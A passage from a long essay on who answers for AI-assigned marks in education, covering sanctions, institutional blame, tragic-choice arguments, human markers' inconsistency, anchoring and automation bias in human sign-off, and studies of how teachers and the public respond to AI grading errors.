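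It is also unclear what a sanction against a marking model would achieve. Leibo and colleagues say that sanctions can deter, satisfy people's wish for justice, remove a faulty system or reform it. Removal and reform don't require a sanction, because the university can already stop using the model and the vendor can already retrain it. A sanction wouldn't deter the model, which owns nothing and so has nothing to lose. A court ruling against the software would satisfy few students' wish for justice. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with more independent agents, which might copy themselves and obtain new credentials.

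Leibo and colleagues suggest giving AI agents a modern version of the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was capped at the fund's value. If an AI agent's owner vanished, such a fund would guarantee victims some compensation. But if a university set up a fund for its marking tool with a similar cap, the university would owe students nothing more once the fund was empty. The fund would also make it easier for the university to blame the tool when students complained, as happens in agency laundering.

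### Problems with making the institution answer

If the university answers for everything, individuals may stop feeling that they need to object. Suppose the lecturer had noticed in earlier years that the tool marked unorthodox answers too low, but said nothing because he considered the tool the department's business. The department's failure shouldn't spare him from criticism. Elish takes a similar view of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, another of her cases. She has no doubt that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects that people looked at little else.

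The university can answer to the student first and then ask the lecturer why he kept quiet. But a university investigating itself has an interest in finding him at fault, so he could still become a crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to the institution. How much to expect of him also depends on what he would have risked by refusing. A professor with a permanent post can decline to sign off marks she hasn't checked, but a lecturer on a fixed-term contract may not dare to. Universities that want staff to refuse need to protect those who do.

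Holding the institution responsible can also hide the responsibility of the people at the top. Rubel and colleagues answer doubts that a group can be responsible by arguing that groups plausibly have reasons for what they do, and that people do resent them. If a group's responsibility is really just that of its members, they add, then the members have laundered their agency. Either way, the head of department still owes an explanation.

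Fines raise a separate problem in public education. When a company pays a fine, its owners lose some of what they gained. A public school would pay from the budget that employs its teachers, so a heavy fine for wrongly failing this year's pupils could leave next year's pupils with one fewer teacher, while the principal who bought the tool might lose nothing. The argument from profit is also weaker here, because the school may have spent its savings on the same pupils. According to Yin and colleagues, under-resourced schools sometimes adopt monitoring and profiling tools because they can't afford counsellors or other support staff. In those cases, the authority that sets the budget had more choice than the school and should answer for some of the consequences.

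These objections apply more to fines than to making schools answer. A regulator could suspend the tool, make the principal explain the decision to parents, or order a re-mark. Re-marking would also be a burden, since 4,000 scripts at twenty minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours. But those hours would go into giving students the right marks, and a department that knew it might have to find the time would have a good reason to test the tool before buying it.

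## The view that some loss of responsibility is worth accepting

Most philosophers who write about responsibility gaps treat a gap as a loss, even when they doubt that gaps exist. A few think that being responsible also burdens people, and that letting a machine decide can sometimes spare them that burden. A simpler argument for delegation is that a student may be better off with a machine that marks her script more accurately than a tired examiner would, even if nobody can explain its marks.

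### Choices that nobody can make cleanly

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so one must be sacrificed. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients will fail someone she had a duty to help. Danaher takes from Bernard Williams the idea that such a duty survives the decision, much as a desire does. Someone who spends the summer in Aruba may still wish they had gone to New York, whereas someone who learns that they married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday.

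Some philosophers deny that these conflicts are real. They say the doctor can't have a duty to save both patients if she can't save both, or that comparing the consequences will show which patient she ought to save. Danaher replies that it may be enough if the conflict seems real to her, because she will feel guilty either way. That reply supports his claim that choosing hurts the chooser, but it gives weaker support to his claim that nobody should have to take responsibility. If the conflict only seems real, there was a right answer and she may have missed it.

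Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that they sacrificed nothing, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with it. Self-deception spares them distress for as long as it lasts. Facing the choice builds character, but it also exposes people to excessive guilt and unfair punishment. Handing it to another person often just moves the burden, as when Facebook's moderators look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Machines, as far as anyone can tell, don't suffer in this way, so delegating to them does less harm, provided that people don't then trace the choice back to some human and blame that person for it. Danaher therefore welcomes some responsibility gaps, but only for tragic choices and only where people have good grounds to trust the system.

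Some decisions in education fit his description. If a nursing course has 30 places and 90 applicants who would all make good nurses, the admissions tutor must weigh exam results against hardship and local need, and turn away 60 people with a strong claim. A school with 10 hours of individual tuition and 25 pupils who need it faces the same kind of choice. Marking does not fit, because a lecturer who gives a script the 62 it deserves sacrifices nobody, and the work is hard only because it takes a long time. Whether a student cheated is also a question of fact, even if a teacher dislikes asking it. Expelling a violent pupil may well be tragic, but the pupil needs someone who will listen to his side.

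Even for the nursing places, a lottery might be good enough. It gives every applicant the same chance, and those rejected can understand why they lost. Danaher accepts lotteries where claims are evenly balanced, but where claims are unequal he wants a system that weighs reasons. In admissions, his case for such a system applies only to a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the applicants' claims are too unequal for a lottery but too close for a tutor to defend a choice between them.

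The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation leaves the delegator just as responsible. Hospital managers who divide a budget badly are responsible for the result, and he sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by letting a machine divide it. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. They can be blameless for going to her whatever she decides, and the point of using her is to separate them from the outcome. But the farmers can ask the arbitrator for her reasons, while an applicant rejected by admissions software may get none.

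Danaher also considers the objection that software makes tragic choices harder to avoid, because somebody has to specify how much each value counts. He agrees that this can happen, but suggests that designers could sometimes leave the weighting deliberately opaque. This would be a mistake for a university. Staff who avoid finding out how their system weighs poverty against exam results are deceiving themselves, which he ranks as the least attractive way of coping with tragic choices. He is more convincing when he asks institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic, and when he proposes insurance funds to compensate people for unforeseen harm.

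### Sparing people from doing wrong

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps without relying on tragic choices or on anyone's distress. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so the same number of poor people go without money they are owed. But when an official makes a mistake, a person is also responsible for a wrong. If that is bad for the official, the government has some reason to prefer the AI system.

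Doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer partly because wrongdoers face guilt, blame and dismissal. Mainz and colleagues add that it is bad to have done wrong even if nothing follows from it. In their example, your daughter Anna and a stranger called Dora are in hospital after a fight that one of them started. Neither remembers anything, and nobody will ever find out who started it. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that it wasn't her.

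One objection is that officials who decide well also gain something. Mainz and colleagues reply that a wrong decision may count for more than a correct one. If a correct decision counts as +10 and a wrong one as −10, two correct decisions total the same as three correct decisions and one racist rejection, yet most people would rather have made only the two. Mainz and colleagues add that even with equal weights, the machine scores higher when officials get most decisions wrong. If the average official gets four decisions in ten right, the official scores (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 per decision, while the machine scores 0 because nobody is responsible for what it does.

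Neither reply helps much with marking. A lecturer who gets one script in fifty badly wrong scores +9.6 on the same scale. The machine would be the better choice only if a wrong mark were more than 49 times as bad for the lecturer as a right one is good. A racist rejection might be that bad, but an honest mistake made after reasonable care may not be wrongdoing.

Mainz and colleagues claim only that this is one reason among many, and they assume for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist. Their reason also counts against human sign-off. If a university automates marking but still requires the lecturer's signature, he remains exposed to the wrongdoing that automation was meant to spare him.

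### Doing without blame

Gogoshin (2024) argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that it is a mistake to assume existing practices of blame deserve saving. These practices are supposed to make people behave better and repair the harm they do. Gogoshin cites research suggesting that blame can make people less willing to reform, particularly people with addictions, and argues that it may teach people to avoid blame rather than harm. Some drivers, for example, keep to the speed limit only because of the fine. Many wrongdoers also lack the means to make amends, and then face more blame for failing to.

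The philosopher Bruce Waller offers an alternative, based on how Toyota changed its factories. At first managers dismissed workers for mistakes, so workers hid them and cars left the line with several defects. Later the company treated reported mistakes as useful information about the production process, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller describes a similar change in air traffic control, where errors fell sharply after controllers could report them without being treated as negligent. Neither case has a comparison group, and other changes may have contributed. Still, the mechanism is plausible for marking, because a lecturer who fears discipline has good reason not to admit signing off scripts without reading them.

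Gogoshin wants AI policy to concentrate on control before a system goes into use. Everyone with a legitimate stake would have to know what the system does and how often and how badly it errs, and agree that its role is necessary and in the public interest. They would then take charge of the consequences together. Gogoshin leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and what makes a role necessary, and both questions are hard for a university to settle. Next year's students can't consent to a tool adopted this year, and a student who opposed the tool may be the one harmed by its errors.

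Toyota's workers had to explain what had gone wrong, or the method would have failed. So even if Gogoshin is right that blame does more harm than good, the student can still ask for an explanation. Blame-free reporting also suits organisations that want to hear about their errors, and is much less suitable for a vendor that hides its error rates to win a contract.

### How much human markers disagree

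The simpler argument for delegation rests on evidence that a student's grade depends partly on who marks her paper. The best figures come from England's national exams for pupils of about 16 and 18. Exam boards there mix answers that a senior examiner has already marked into each examiner's queue, without identifying them. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for the exams regulator by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used about 16.4 million comparisons of marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them based on these answers. It estimated how likely candidates were to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would produce. The probability ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one step of the definitive one was at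 least 0.95.

Earlier figures support this. According to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, the average probability of receiving the "correct" grade was just over 50 per cent for English literature, about 85 per cent for physics and about 95 per cent for French. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the British think tank HEPI, applies the 2018 figures to candidates taking three subjects. About 81 in 100 candidates taking mathematics, further mathematics and physics would receive the correct grade in all three, compared with about 20 in 100 taking English language, English literature and history.

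"Right" is too strong a word here because, as Rhead and colleagues point out, an essay may have more than one legitimate mark. The boards record only one, so some of the disagreement isn't error. A student who just misses a university place may not find that comforting, since another legitimate marker would have let her in. The data are also old. Sherwood, a critic of the grading system, complains that the regulator, Ofqual, has published these figures for 14 subjects only once. Ofqual told an MP in 2025 that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other systems.

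A machine could give the same script the same mark every time and still mark badly, as it would if it gave every essay 50. The University of Passau's *AI passes as second corrector in exams* describes a study, published in *Scientific Reports*, that tested the quality of AI marking. Trained markers and OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed 300 answers to six open questions from a macroeconomics course, 50 answers to each. To judge GPT-4 without assuming that the humans were right, the researchers measured how far the human markers agreed with one another, then replaced one of them with GPT-4 and checked whether agreement rose or fell.

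GPT-4 ranked answers about as well as the humans did. It was slightly worse at awarding points and gave higher marks, in some cases by almost a whole grade. The researchers recommend using it as a second examiner, with people still writing the model answers and re-checking the marks. Their method can't detect a prejudice that all the markers share, because a model with the same prejudice would agree with them more. Newer models may mark better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but the test doesn't establish that a machine makes fewer serious errors than people do, and the argument for delegation depends on that.

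### Fewer errors against better explanations

Suppose, as an invented example, that the student's department has 4,000 scripts to mark. Its examiners, working without the tool, get 6 per cent badly wrong but can explain every mark. The tool, working alone, gets 2 per cent badly wrong, but nobody can explain its marks. Explanations help students spot mistakes, so suppose also that half of the examiners' bad errors are corrected, but only one in ten of the tool's.

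| | Examiners | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong marks | 240 | 80 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 120 | 8 |
| Left standing | 120 | 72 |

The tool still does better. The examiners would match it only if students got 168 of the 240 errors corrected, or 70 per cent, which looks optimistic. Tes (2025) reports that schools and students in England challenged only 4.6 per cent of grades that year, down from 5.1 per cent, though students whose grades are too high have no reason to complain. A student who knew nothing about how she would be marked, and cared only about getting the right result, should choose the tool.

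She might choose differently if she knew she tended to give unusual answers. The examiners' errors are scattered, but suppose 70 of the tool's 80 errors fall on the 100 students who used an unorthodox method. Their risk of a badly wrong mark rises from 6 to 70 per cent, while everyone else's falls to about one in 390. Adding up marks from several papers won't help these 100 students either. Rhead and colleagues found that harsh and lenient marks tend to cancel out across a qualification, but a tool that undervalues a student's method will mark her down on every paper.

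Defenders of the tool can say that a pattern is easier to correct than scattered mistakes. Once somebody notices it, an examiner can re-mark those 100 scripts in about 33 hours, while finding the examiners' 240 errors would mean reading all 4,000 again. Uniform generosity like GPT-4's is even easier to correct, since a department can adjust the scale. But these corrections depend on somebody being responsible for looking for patterns, so the department can't give up that kind of responsibility and keep the benefit.

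The other reply concerns the student who got 31. If the tool's errors are independent of the examiners', about 235 students a year gain from the switch, and about 75 get a wrong mark where an examiner would have given the right one. She may be one of the 75. The university can reasonably defend buying the tool by telling her that three times as many students used to get wrong marks, but her answer is still worth 62, and she has just as strong a claim to a proper mark even if few others are in her position.

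Meeting that claim needn't take much staff time. If 400 students fail and the department has an examiner read all their scripts at twenty minutes each, the work takes about 133 hours, a tenth of the time needed to mark everything by hand. As with any re-mark, the examiner can give the student reasons without knowing how the tool reached 31. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the original mark, but that matters much less under this arrangement.

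The arrangement works because a person can still read the script, but predictions are harder to check. If an early-warning system identifies future dropouts better than tutors can, using patterns nobody can follow, a tutor who reads a student's record may be unable to tell whether the system was right about her. That seems acceptable when the result is an offer of extra tutorials. It is much harder to accept when a college uses the prediction to refuse her a place, because she then cannot prove it wrong by finishing the course.

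## Whether a person who checks an AI's decision is still making it

Almost every safeguard for AI marking relies on a person to review the machine's mark and approve or change it. If the lecturer who approved a mark judged the student's answer himself, he is as responsible for it as if he had marked the script by hand. If he only signed the form, the decision belongs to whoever arranged for the tool's marks to go through. The EU's AI Act relies on something like the first case when it makes human oversight a safeguard for high-risk systems.

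British universities usually defend AI marking by saying that the model does a first pass, an academic signs it off, and judgement stays "firmly with the educator", as a vice-provost put it. Jim Dickinson, who quotes the remark in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), doubts this. He thinks that once a marker sees a number, it becomes the default and disagreeing with it takes effort.

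A person's signature on a decision doesn't show whether they made it, because it looks the same if they only approved the AI's output. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, reports an argument by legal researchers that an AI system is the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically. They include cases where a person approves the output without scrutiny, perhaps because an employer told them to.

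Still, someone who signs without re-marking may have decided something. A professor who signs off an experienced assistant's marks after reading a handful has judged the assistant. Likewise, a lecturer who knows that the tool gets 98 scripts in 100 about right, and signs for that reason, has judged the tool. The difference is that the assistant read the scripts, whereas nobody read the student's. (Even a lecturer who was only a name on the form has something to answer for, since he let people believe that he had checked.)

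### How checking goes wrong

Automation bias is the habit of going along with a machine's suggestion, and it can lead people to skip checking the work because the machine has already assessed it. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen, whatever its source. If an AI gives a script 38, a lecturer with automation bias assumes the mark is justified and moves on. An anchored lecturer reads the script properly and decides it deserves more than 38, but settles on 50 when he would have given it 62 without seeing the AI's mark.

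The remedies differ too. More time, or a reminder that the tool makes mistakes, might help the lecturer who didn't look. The lecturer who looked but was anchored by the tool's mark needed to write down his own mark first.

Checking is also harder than it sounds. Williamson warns that people may check work less well than they would do it themselves, especially when most of it is right and the procedure lets them skip the thinking. Both conditions apply when a lecturer signs off a good tool's marks. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to sustain, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. So a more accurate tool can lead to worse checking. If the tool's error rate fell from one script in fifty to one in two hundred, a lecturer with 120 scripts would often find no bad marks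 in the whole batch, and would have little reason to expect one next year.

### Two tests of control

People who worried about autonomous weapons met this problem earlier. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why it isn't enough to keep an operator somewhere in the chain of command. The operator often has little information and little time, and people tend to accept passively what an automated system proposes. Critics therefore asked for "meaningful" human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to say what that would take. They started from work on free will, in which some philosophers hold that control over an action depends on being responsive to reasons. They proposed two conditions:

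- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands it and its moral significance.

In the student's case, the system is the whole marking arrangement, including the lecturer. The tracking test for his signature is whether he would still sign if somebody swapped her script for a much worse one and the tool still proposed 38. If he would, his signature doesn't respond to the script, and any responsiveness in the arrangement comes from the tool. A lecturer who approves 120 marks in two hours adds almost no responsiveness, beyond catching a blank page. A lecturer who reads every script marked between 35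 and 45 adds a good deal for those scripts but nothing for the one marked 31.

An AI tool may respond to some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a marking model might respond to each correct step in a script and still penalise the independent thinking that the course was meant to encourage. A person who reads the script could notice this.

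Tracing gives a different result, because it requires only one suitable person. The lecturer may not qualify if nobody has told him what the tool tends to get wrong, but the head of department may if she studied the error rates and understood what a wrongful fail does to a student. The arrangement would then pass the tracing test, with her as the person identified, even if everyone who signed off on the decision did so without really checking it. Baum and colleagues distinguish a role that someone really carries out from one they have only been formally assigned, and the lecturer's role as checker could easily be the second kind. So could the role of a safety driver in a self-driving test car, such as the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

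Neither test specifies how much control is enough. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a person who checks a mark may be partly making the decision. Researchers can measure how far teachers' marks respond to the student's work once a machine has proposed a mark.

### What 1,339 Greek teachers did with a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to running the tracking test on teachers. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. For half of the teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the other half, one answer was right and the fair mark was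 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, was the distance between that mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

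| Source of the suggested 5 | Average gap when the fair mark was 8 | Average gap when the fair mark was 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| An AI system | 1.58 | 1.81 |

When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system than if they thought it came from a colleague. The raw difference is 0.20 points. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, it is 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22 per cent of the gap that teachers left when the mark came from a colleague.

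When the 5 was too generous, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.11, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a separate analysis of all the teachers together found that the label's effect differed between harsh and generous marks.

Both the 38 and the 31 were too harsh, which is the kind of error that teachers corrected less under the AI label. But 0.30 points out of 10 is only three marks out of 100. The error that remained under either label is more striking, because these teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers. The fair mark rose by 6 points between the two versions of the work. The gaps imply that teachers' average marks rose by at least 2.6 points when the suggestion came from an AI system, and by at least 2.7 when it came from a colleague. (The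 averages rose further if some teachers overshot the fair mark.) So the teachers were judging the work, but the suggested 5 may have held them back. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the shortfall was anchoring, because no group marked the same work without a suggestion, and some teachers may have valued the answers differently.

The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, adding between 0.44 and 0.53 points to the gap in each group. The effect was close to zero for their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. If the result for humanities teachers holds up, it is a concern for essay marking, where the right mark is least obvious.

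The teachers also rated whoever had suggested the mark of 5 on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted statistically for about 73 per cent of the label's effect, and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they overlap. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let a harsh mark stand when they see the AI system as competent and accountable for its decisions. If they are right, a checker may relax because someone or something else seems to be answering for the mark, even though a marking model can't answer for it.

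This explanation is less well supported than the main result. The teachers gave their ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithmic ones in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the AI label raising their opinion of the grader. The researchers recommend designing tools to signal competence and accountability so that teachers will scrutinise them properly, but their own explanation is that impressions of competence and accountability led teachers to leave harsh marks unchanged.

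The teachers' general distrust of AI didn't protect the students either. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubted that it was ethical, though 48 per cent used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

### What a vignette leaves out

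The teachers were responding to a short invented case in an online survey that typically took about seven minutes, and their answers affected no real student. The sample was also older and better qualified than Greek teachers in general.

Real marking differs from the vignette in ways that could push the result in either direction. Markers have no list of right and wrong answers, and they are tired and short of time, so they may rely on the tool more. But Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity might prompt markers to think for themselves, and knowing that a student could lose her place might have the same effect. The vignette also left out the long run of sensible marks that makes checking dull, because each teacher saw only one suggestion, which was wrong.

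Outside teaching, experts sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists an AI system's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online also responded too little to AI predictions, but made less effort when the AI was confident.

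A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI system is clearly making the decision, so whether a checker makes the decision is a separate question from whether the checker improves it. The radiology study concludes that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI system, and rarely to a person assisted by one. In a university, software might mark the weekly quiz and lecturers the essays, with no sign-off on either, which would make it much easier to say who had decided each mark.

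The order in which people see the AI's recommendation and form their own view also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers had thought this less likely among experienced clinicians than among laypeople. This finding is the strongest reason to think that hiding the tool's mark would help, although diagnosing a patient differs from judging an essay.

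### How much checking the saving can survive

Williamson's working paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026 to encourage discussion, compares several ways of combining human and AI marking. For the option in which AI generates the marks and a person reviews every response, Williamson lists "No efficiency gain" and the risk of anchoring and uncritical review. Dickinson applies this to universities, arguing that the academic saves time only by not redoing the thinking, and that the mark is then no longer the academic's judgement.

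An invented example shows how steep the trade-off between checking time and errors caught can be. A department has 1,000 scripts, which would take 333 hours to mark by hand at twenty minutes each. Its AI tool gets 20 of the marks badly wrong. The share of these errors that each level of checking would catch is a guess.

| What the checker does with each script | Minutes per script | Bad marks corrected | Bad marks left | Hours saved |
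|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 333 |
| Glances at the mark and approves it | 1 | 2 | 18 | 317 |
| Skims the answer | 5 | 8 | 12 | 250 |
| Reads it through | 12 | 14 | 6 | 133 |
| Marks it again | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

More thorough checking leaves fewer errors but saves less time, and each further correction takes more time. Glancing takes about 8 hours for each bad mark corrected, while going from reading to re-marking takes 33 extra hours for each additional one. A department that advertises both a human check on every mark and a saving of 317 hours is in the second row, where 18 of the 20 bad marks remain uncorrected.

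The table assumes that a checker who notices an error corrects it fully, but many of the Greek teachers did not. If checkers who read the scripts through corrected only half of the 14 errors they noticed, 13 bad marks would remain and the department would still have spent 200 hours.

It also leaves out accurate marks that a checker changes to wrong ones. Suppose examiners working unaided would badly mismark 60 of the 1,000 scripts. An examiner who replaced the tool's mark with his own whenever they differed would leave about 60 scripts badly mismarked, three times as many as the tool alone. So the last row is plausible only if somebody else settles the disagreements. Williamson recommends review by a second marker, which takes even more time.

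Another option is parallel marking, in which the examiner marks each script without seeing the tool's mark and a reviewer looks at those where the two differ badly. Williamson notes that this avoids anchoring and gives the exam board a way to monitor its markers. On the same figures, and if the tool's errors are unrelated to the examiner's, the reviewer would have about 78 scripts to check. That would take 26 hours and bring the department's total to 359, more than without the tool. But only about six bad marks would be left, one that neither the examiner nor the tool caught and five that the reviewer got wrong, compared with 60 from marking by hand. Parallel marking also leaves little doubt about who made the decision, because an examiner judges every script before the tool's mark can influence them.

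Re-marking only the scripts that the tool fails takes less time, 33 hours if 100 of the 1,000 fail. But an examiner who knows that every script in the pile failed has an anchor even if the marks are hidden. Mixing in 100 scripts that passed would hide which ones failed. This would take another 33 hours, and the department would still save about 267. The scheme wouldn't help most students whose work deserved a good pass but got a bare one from the tool.

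Departments might prefer to let the tool choose the scripts that need a human marker. Williamson points out that the confidence levels current AI systems report don't reliably match how often they are right, so a script given 31 with high confidence might never reach a human marker. Letting the tool choose could also be unfair, because in practice the flagged students would face slightly different criteria from everyone else. If the department checks a random sample instead and finds a bad mark that nobody can explain, it has to decide whether to re-mark every script.

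This dispute affects how much Ofqual's rules require. Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, but Williamson leaves open which kinds of human monitoring count as meaningful oversight. If a one-minute approval counted, the rule would require very little.

### Studies of real courses, and training

Studies in real courses have mostly measured how well machine and human marks agree. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) randomly assigned students' work in a bioinformatics course to human markers or to one of six language models, without telling the students which. The models replaced the teaching assistants, so the study had no human checker to test. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) examined how consistent human and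 AI marks were, as a step towards combining them.

*When LLMs Help* (2026) comes closer to the checker's situation. It reports substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants over marks in a mathematics-style course where students write proofs. The assistants nonetheless found the model's feedback useful for work with major errors. If people and models often disagree, a checker can't treat every difference as the model's mistake, and may have a real decision to make on many scripts. But a department would save little time if its checkers made all those decisions carefully.

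Training might make people better at checking AI decisions, but we don't yet have the evidence to say. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, published in August 2026, reports that the team behind the Greek experiment is developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. Megalokonomou says there that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team has also registered a separate experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). The team plans to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short rationale, and to make some of the suggestions wrong. Comparing the results with those of the group given no suggestion would show how much of the error comes from anchoring. The registry entry lists no results. The experiment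 is also another online survey of invented cases, so it won't show how teachers use AI marks after hours of marking real work.

### What result would settle it

An experiment in ordinary marking could settle the question. English exam boards already slip answers with known marks into examiners' queues, and a board or university could do the same with copies of old scripts, so that no current student was at risk. On some of these scripts, the AI tool's mark would be too high or too low by a known amount. One group of markers would sign off the tool's marks at the normal pace, another would mark the same scripts before seeing the tool's marks, and a third would work without the tool.

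If the signers' final marks were nearly as close to the known marks as those of the other two groups, the signers would be judging the scripts and could fairly be asked to answer for the marks. If their marks followed the tool's regardless of what was in the script, they would only be approving its decisions, and whoever designed the procedure would have to answer for the marks. People would still argue about results in between, because the two tests of control don't specify how responsive a checker must be.

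The experiment should therefore vary how much time signers get. Suppose they corrected most of the planted errors when they had twelve minutes a script and hardly any when they had one. Whether the lecturer decided the student's mark would then depend largely on the time he had for each script, which the department usually sets.

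## Whom people blame, and how delegating changes conduct

Danaher expects a student who has just failed to want somebody punished, even though she doesn't know how many minutes her lecturer had for each script. Elish expects the lecturer to become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Researchers can test both predictions by describing a machine's mistake to people and asking what they think. They can also test the worry that people behave worse when they hand work to a machine because the result no longer feels like their own doing.

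Experimental philosophy uses surveys and experiments to study how people judge questions that philosophers debate. *University teachers' perceptions of responsibility and artificial intelligence in higher education* (McGrath, Cerratto Pargman and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to lecturers. Other researchers have studied the general public's views, mostly about courts and cars.

### Blame for a bail decision

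Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two online experiments with about 200 Americans each. Participants read about defendants from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone was to reoffend if released before trial. In one experiment, a judge took advice from either an AI program or another judge, and always followed it. In the other, either an AI program or a human judge decided alone. Each participant saw eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human, and learned whether the defendant had committed a new crime within two years.

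After each case, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered eight kinds of responsibility.

| Kind of responsibility | Example of what participants rated | Who got higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Task, authority, skill and obligation (four kinds) | It is the agent's task to protect the defendant's rights | Humans, by more than 0.2 points |
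| Answerability | The agent should justify the advice | Human advisers, by 0.17 points; no clear difference between decision-makers |
| Cause | The agent's decision led to the outcome | No clear difference |
| Blame or praise | The agent deserves blame for the outcome | No clear difference for blame; human decision-makers got more praise, by 0.46 points |
| Liability | The agent should compensate those harmed | No clear difference |

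Participants thought that looking after the defendant was more the human's job than the machine's, but when things went wrong they blamed the two about equally. They were not keen to blame anyone, though. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all, below cause and praise, which averaged close to zero. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small one.

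Participants blamed the AI and the humans equally, which is a little odd given their other ratings. Lima and colleagues explain it with a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, in which people first ask whether someone caused a harm and meant to. If the harm was unintended, people then ask whether that person should have prevented it and was able to. Participants saw the AI and the humans as equally causal, which fits equal blame at the first step. But they also thought the AI had less skill and less of an obligation, so it should have received less blame at the later steps. Perhaps most participants stopped at the first step.

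The experiment with advisers can't test the crumple zone, because nobody rated the judge who followed the advice. In the student's case, this is like asking whether a marking tool deserves as much blame as a human assistant who proposed the same 38, without asking about the lecturer who signed it. Lima and colleagues report that some of their results partly conflict with earlier research on self-driving vehicles, and they cite *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and others. Both results could be true, since people might blame an AI adviser as much as a human one and still blame a driver more than the car that shared control.

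Blaming the driver more may also be right. On most views a car can't be at fault, but a driver can be careless, so the driver should get more of the blame when both go wrong. To show that people blame the nearest human too much, researchers would need an independent judgment of how much blame that human deserved. They could get round this with a survey that described both the 38 cases the lecturer could have caught and the 31 he missed despite reasonable care, and checked whether people blamed him less for the 31.

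### Do people see a gap?

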